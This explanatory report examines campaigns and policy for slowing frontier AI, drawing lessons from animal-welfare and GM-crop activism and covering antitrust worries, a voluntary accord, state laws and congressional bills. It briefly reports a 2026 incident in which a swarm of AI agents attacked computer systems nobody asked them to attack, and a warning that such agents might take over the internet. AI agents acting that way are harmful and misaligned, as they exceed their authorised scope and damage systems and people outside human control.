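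Full publication may also cost a company more than $20 million, because test results can embarrass it, help its rivals, or become evidence in court. Developers' own warnings have been used as evidence in the non-profits' suit to stop new models.

### Lessons from eggs and crops

Since 2023, people worried about AI have debated whether to campaign against companies as animal-welfare groups do. Those groups won about 3,000 new corporate policies in a decade. Of the companies whose deadline for giving up caged-hen eggs had passed, 88 percent had done so, a much better record than for the emissions targets. Some groups negotiated politely, while others threatened bad publicity. Supporters of this approach thought AI safety had plenty of experts and a few protesters, but lacked permanent organisations that pressed specific companies for specific changes.

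A former campaigner at The Humane League, an animal-welfare group, agreed about the gap but doubted that the method would work on AI developers. A food company can switch to cage-free eggs within months and pay somewhat more for one ingredient, so even a moderate campaign can cost it more than giving in. An AI developer that falls behind in a race for a transformative technology could lose far more, with no obvious limit.

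Others replied that the race also makes developers vulnerable. If a few months' lead is worth billions, a campaign that threatens a few months' delay has considerable leverage. The former campaigner accepted this. Refusing data centres has come closest to such a threat, but the people doing so mostly want something else.

The former campaigner also worried about vague promises, which companies like because nobody can enforce them. Animal-welfare groups faced a similar problem when they wanted healthier breeds of chicken but didn't yet know which were best, so they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds an independent certifier later approved. An AI developer could similarly promise to run and publish whatever tests a trusted outside body approves.

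Campaigners also have to decide how to respond when a company concedes something, but not enough. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* gives the example of Mercy for Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for promising better treatment of its chickens. By doing so, the group signaled to competitors that moving first would be rewarded. One commenter on the essay at first wanted to keep up the pressure anyway, because radical groups can make moderate ones look reasonable. The commenter withdrew the objection after the author replied that attacking an improvement is different from demanding a bigger one.

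The European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops are more encouraging for people who want to halt a technology. Opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France between 1996 and 1999, and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. The supermarket Iceland dropped GM ingredients in 1998, and other large chains soon followed. Several governments had already imposed national bans, and in 1999 the EU in effect stopped approving new GM crops for some years. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protests raised the probability of this moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. The estimate is one person's judgment, and Harrison has taken part in AI protests.

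The protesters against GM food had advantages that AI campaigners lack. GM food offered shoppers very little, and supermarkets could buy other ingredients, whereas hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. Green parties in several governments supported the protesters. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had also made people suspicious of what scientists and farmers were doing, although neither involved GM crops.

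AI may have had a comparable event in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei cites this incident and the speed of recent progress as his reasons for wanting to slow down, and does not mention the protests outside his office.

Some people who want stricter rules would prefer not to build a mass movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the researcher Anton Leicht, who fears that such a movement would adopt simplistic slogans and unworkable proposals. But working quietly through experts has had setbacks too. Experts helped shape President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked.

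### Missing victims, private tests and antitrust law

Campaigners against a future AI catastrophe have no victims to point to, whereas the families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI could describe what had happened to their children. In a trial with 3,467 British adults, the research group Social Change Lab compared how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On a scale where environmental damage scored 100, human extinction scored 14, the lowest of all the harms. Recent campaigns seem to fit this pattern. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

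Outsiders also have trouble checking the most important tests. IIHS can buy a car and crash it, and anyone can pay for access to a released chatbot. But developers also have stronger, unreleased models and decide who may examine them. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could make a real difference because they are supposed to examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Admitting them is a change in organisation, the third of the five steps. It will help most if the evaluators can publish bad news without losing their access.

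Agreements between developers would solve the problem of rivals, but they carry a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claim the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses. Public support for a slowdown is not in itself an agreement, so the subscribers will need to prove more. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks, and gives a reluctant company a respectable excuse to avoid them.

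Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that binds every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies could follow the same rule without having to negotiate it among themselves.

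### Promises to governments

Developers have so far mostly made promises. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models, guard them against theft and report on their limits. More companies joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures matched the promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for preventing model theft was only 17 percent, although companies have some reason to keep quiet about their security.

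*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no binding rules.

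Nobody can yet tell whether the companies will keep to the accord. The chemical industry's code also relied on companies to supervise themselves, and its members' pollution did not measurably improve even after outside audits began. The accord may also make a law seem less urgent, as modest voluntary measures did in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's experiments.

### State laws

Three states have turned some of these promises into legal duties for the largest developers.

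| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

All three laws grew out of more ambitious ideas or borrowed from laws that did. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated to remove that ban and to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes.

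The laws therefore concentrate on disclosure, the easier of the two demands to meet. A developer largely writes its own framework, so it could follow a weak one faithfully and still release a dangerous model. But it can no longer quietly stop publishing, and false statements about its safety practices can now bring penalties. Illinois's auditors should make such statements easier to catch.

In the case of GM, strict European countries pulled the whole EU towards stricter rules. American states may be able to do the same for AI, though sceptics doubted this in 2023 because developers could move their headquarters. New York and Illinois followed California within a year, and a developer would have to give up a large market to escape all three laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

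### Congress after the midterms

Congress has not passed a comparable law, although the public has wanted one for some time. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But Gilens and Page (2014) examined nearly 1,800 policy questions and found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the US government did. Organised interests had much more effect, and they can influence policy more easily when voters aren't paying attention.

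Voters paid more attention to AI in November 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, the industry's main network of political funds, had started with more than $100 million. Its side did poorly, and groups that favour stricter rules did well. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January. But AI doesn't seem to have decided many races outside local contests and ballot measures, and few candidates ran on the danger of losing control of AI.

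By early December, members of Congress had made three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

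The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what campaigners for a slowdown want, and Amodei now asks for something similar, including "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. But his company, Anthropic, has a strong interest in avoiding such limits. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic's main plan is to have AI build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic would accept a limit that applied to everyone. Its lobbying on details such as how low the limit is and who measures it will be a better guide to whether it would than Amodei's essay.

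Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Five weeks before the election, he was celebrating a voluntary accord. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, while Amodei warned in September that a badly behaved swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.
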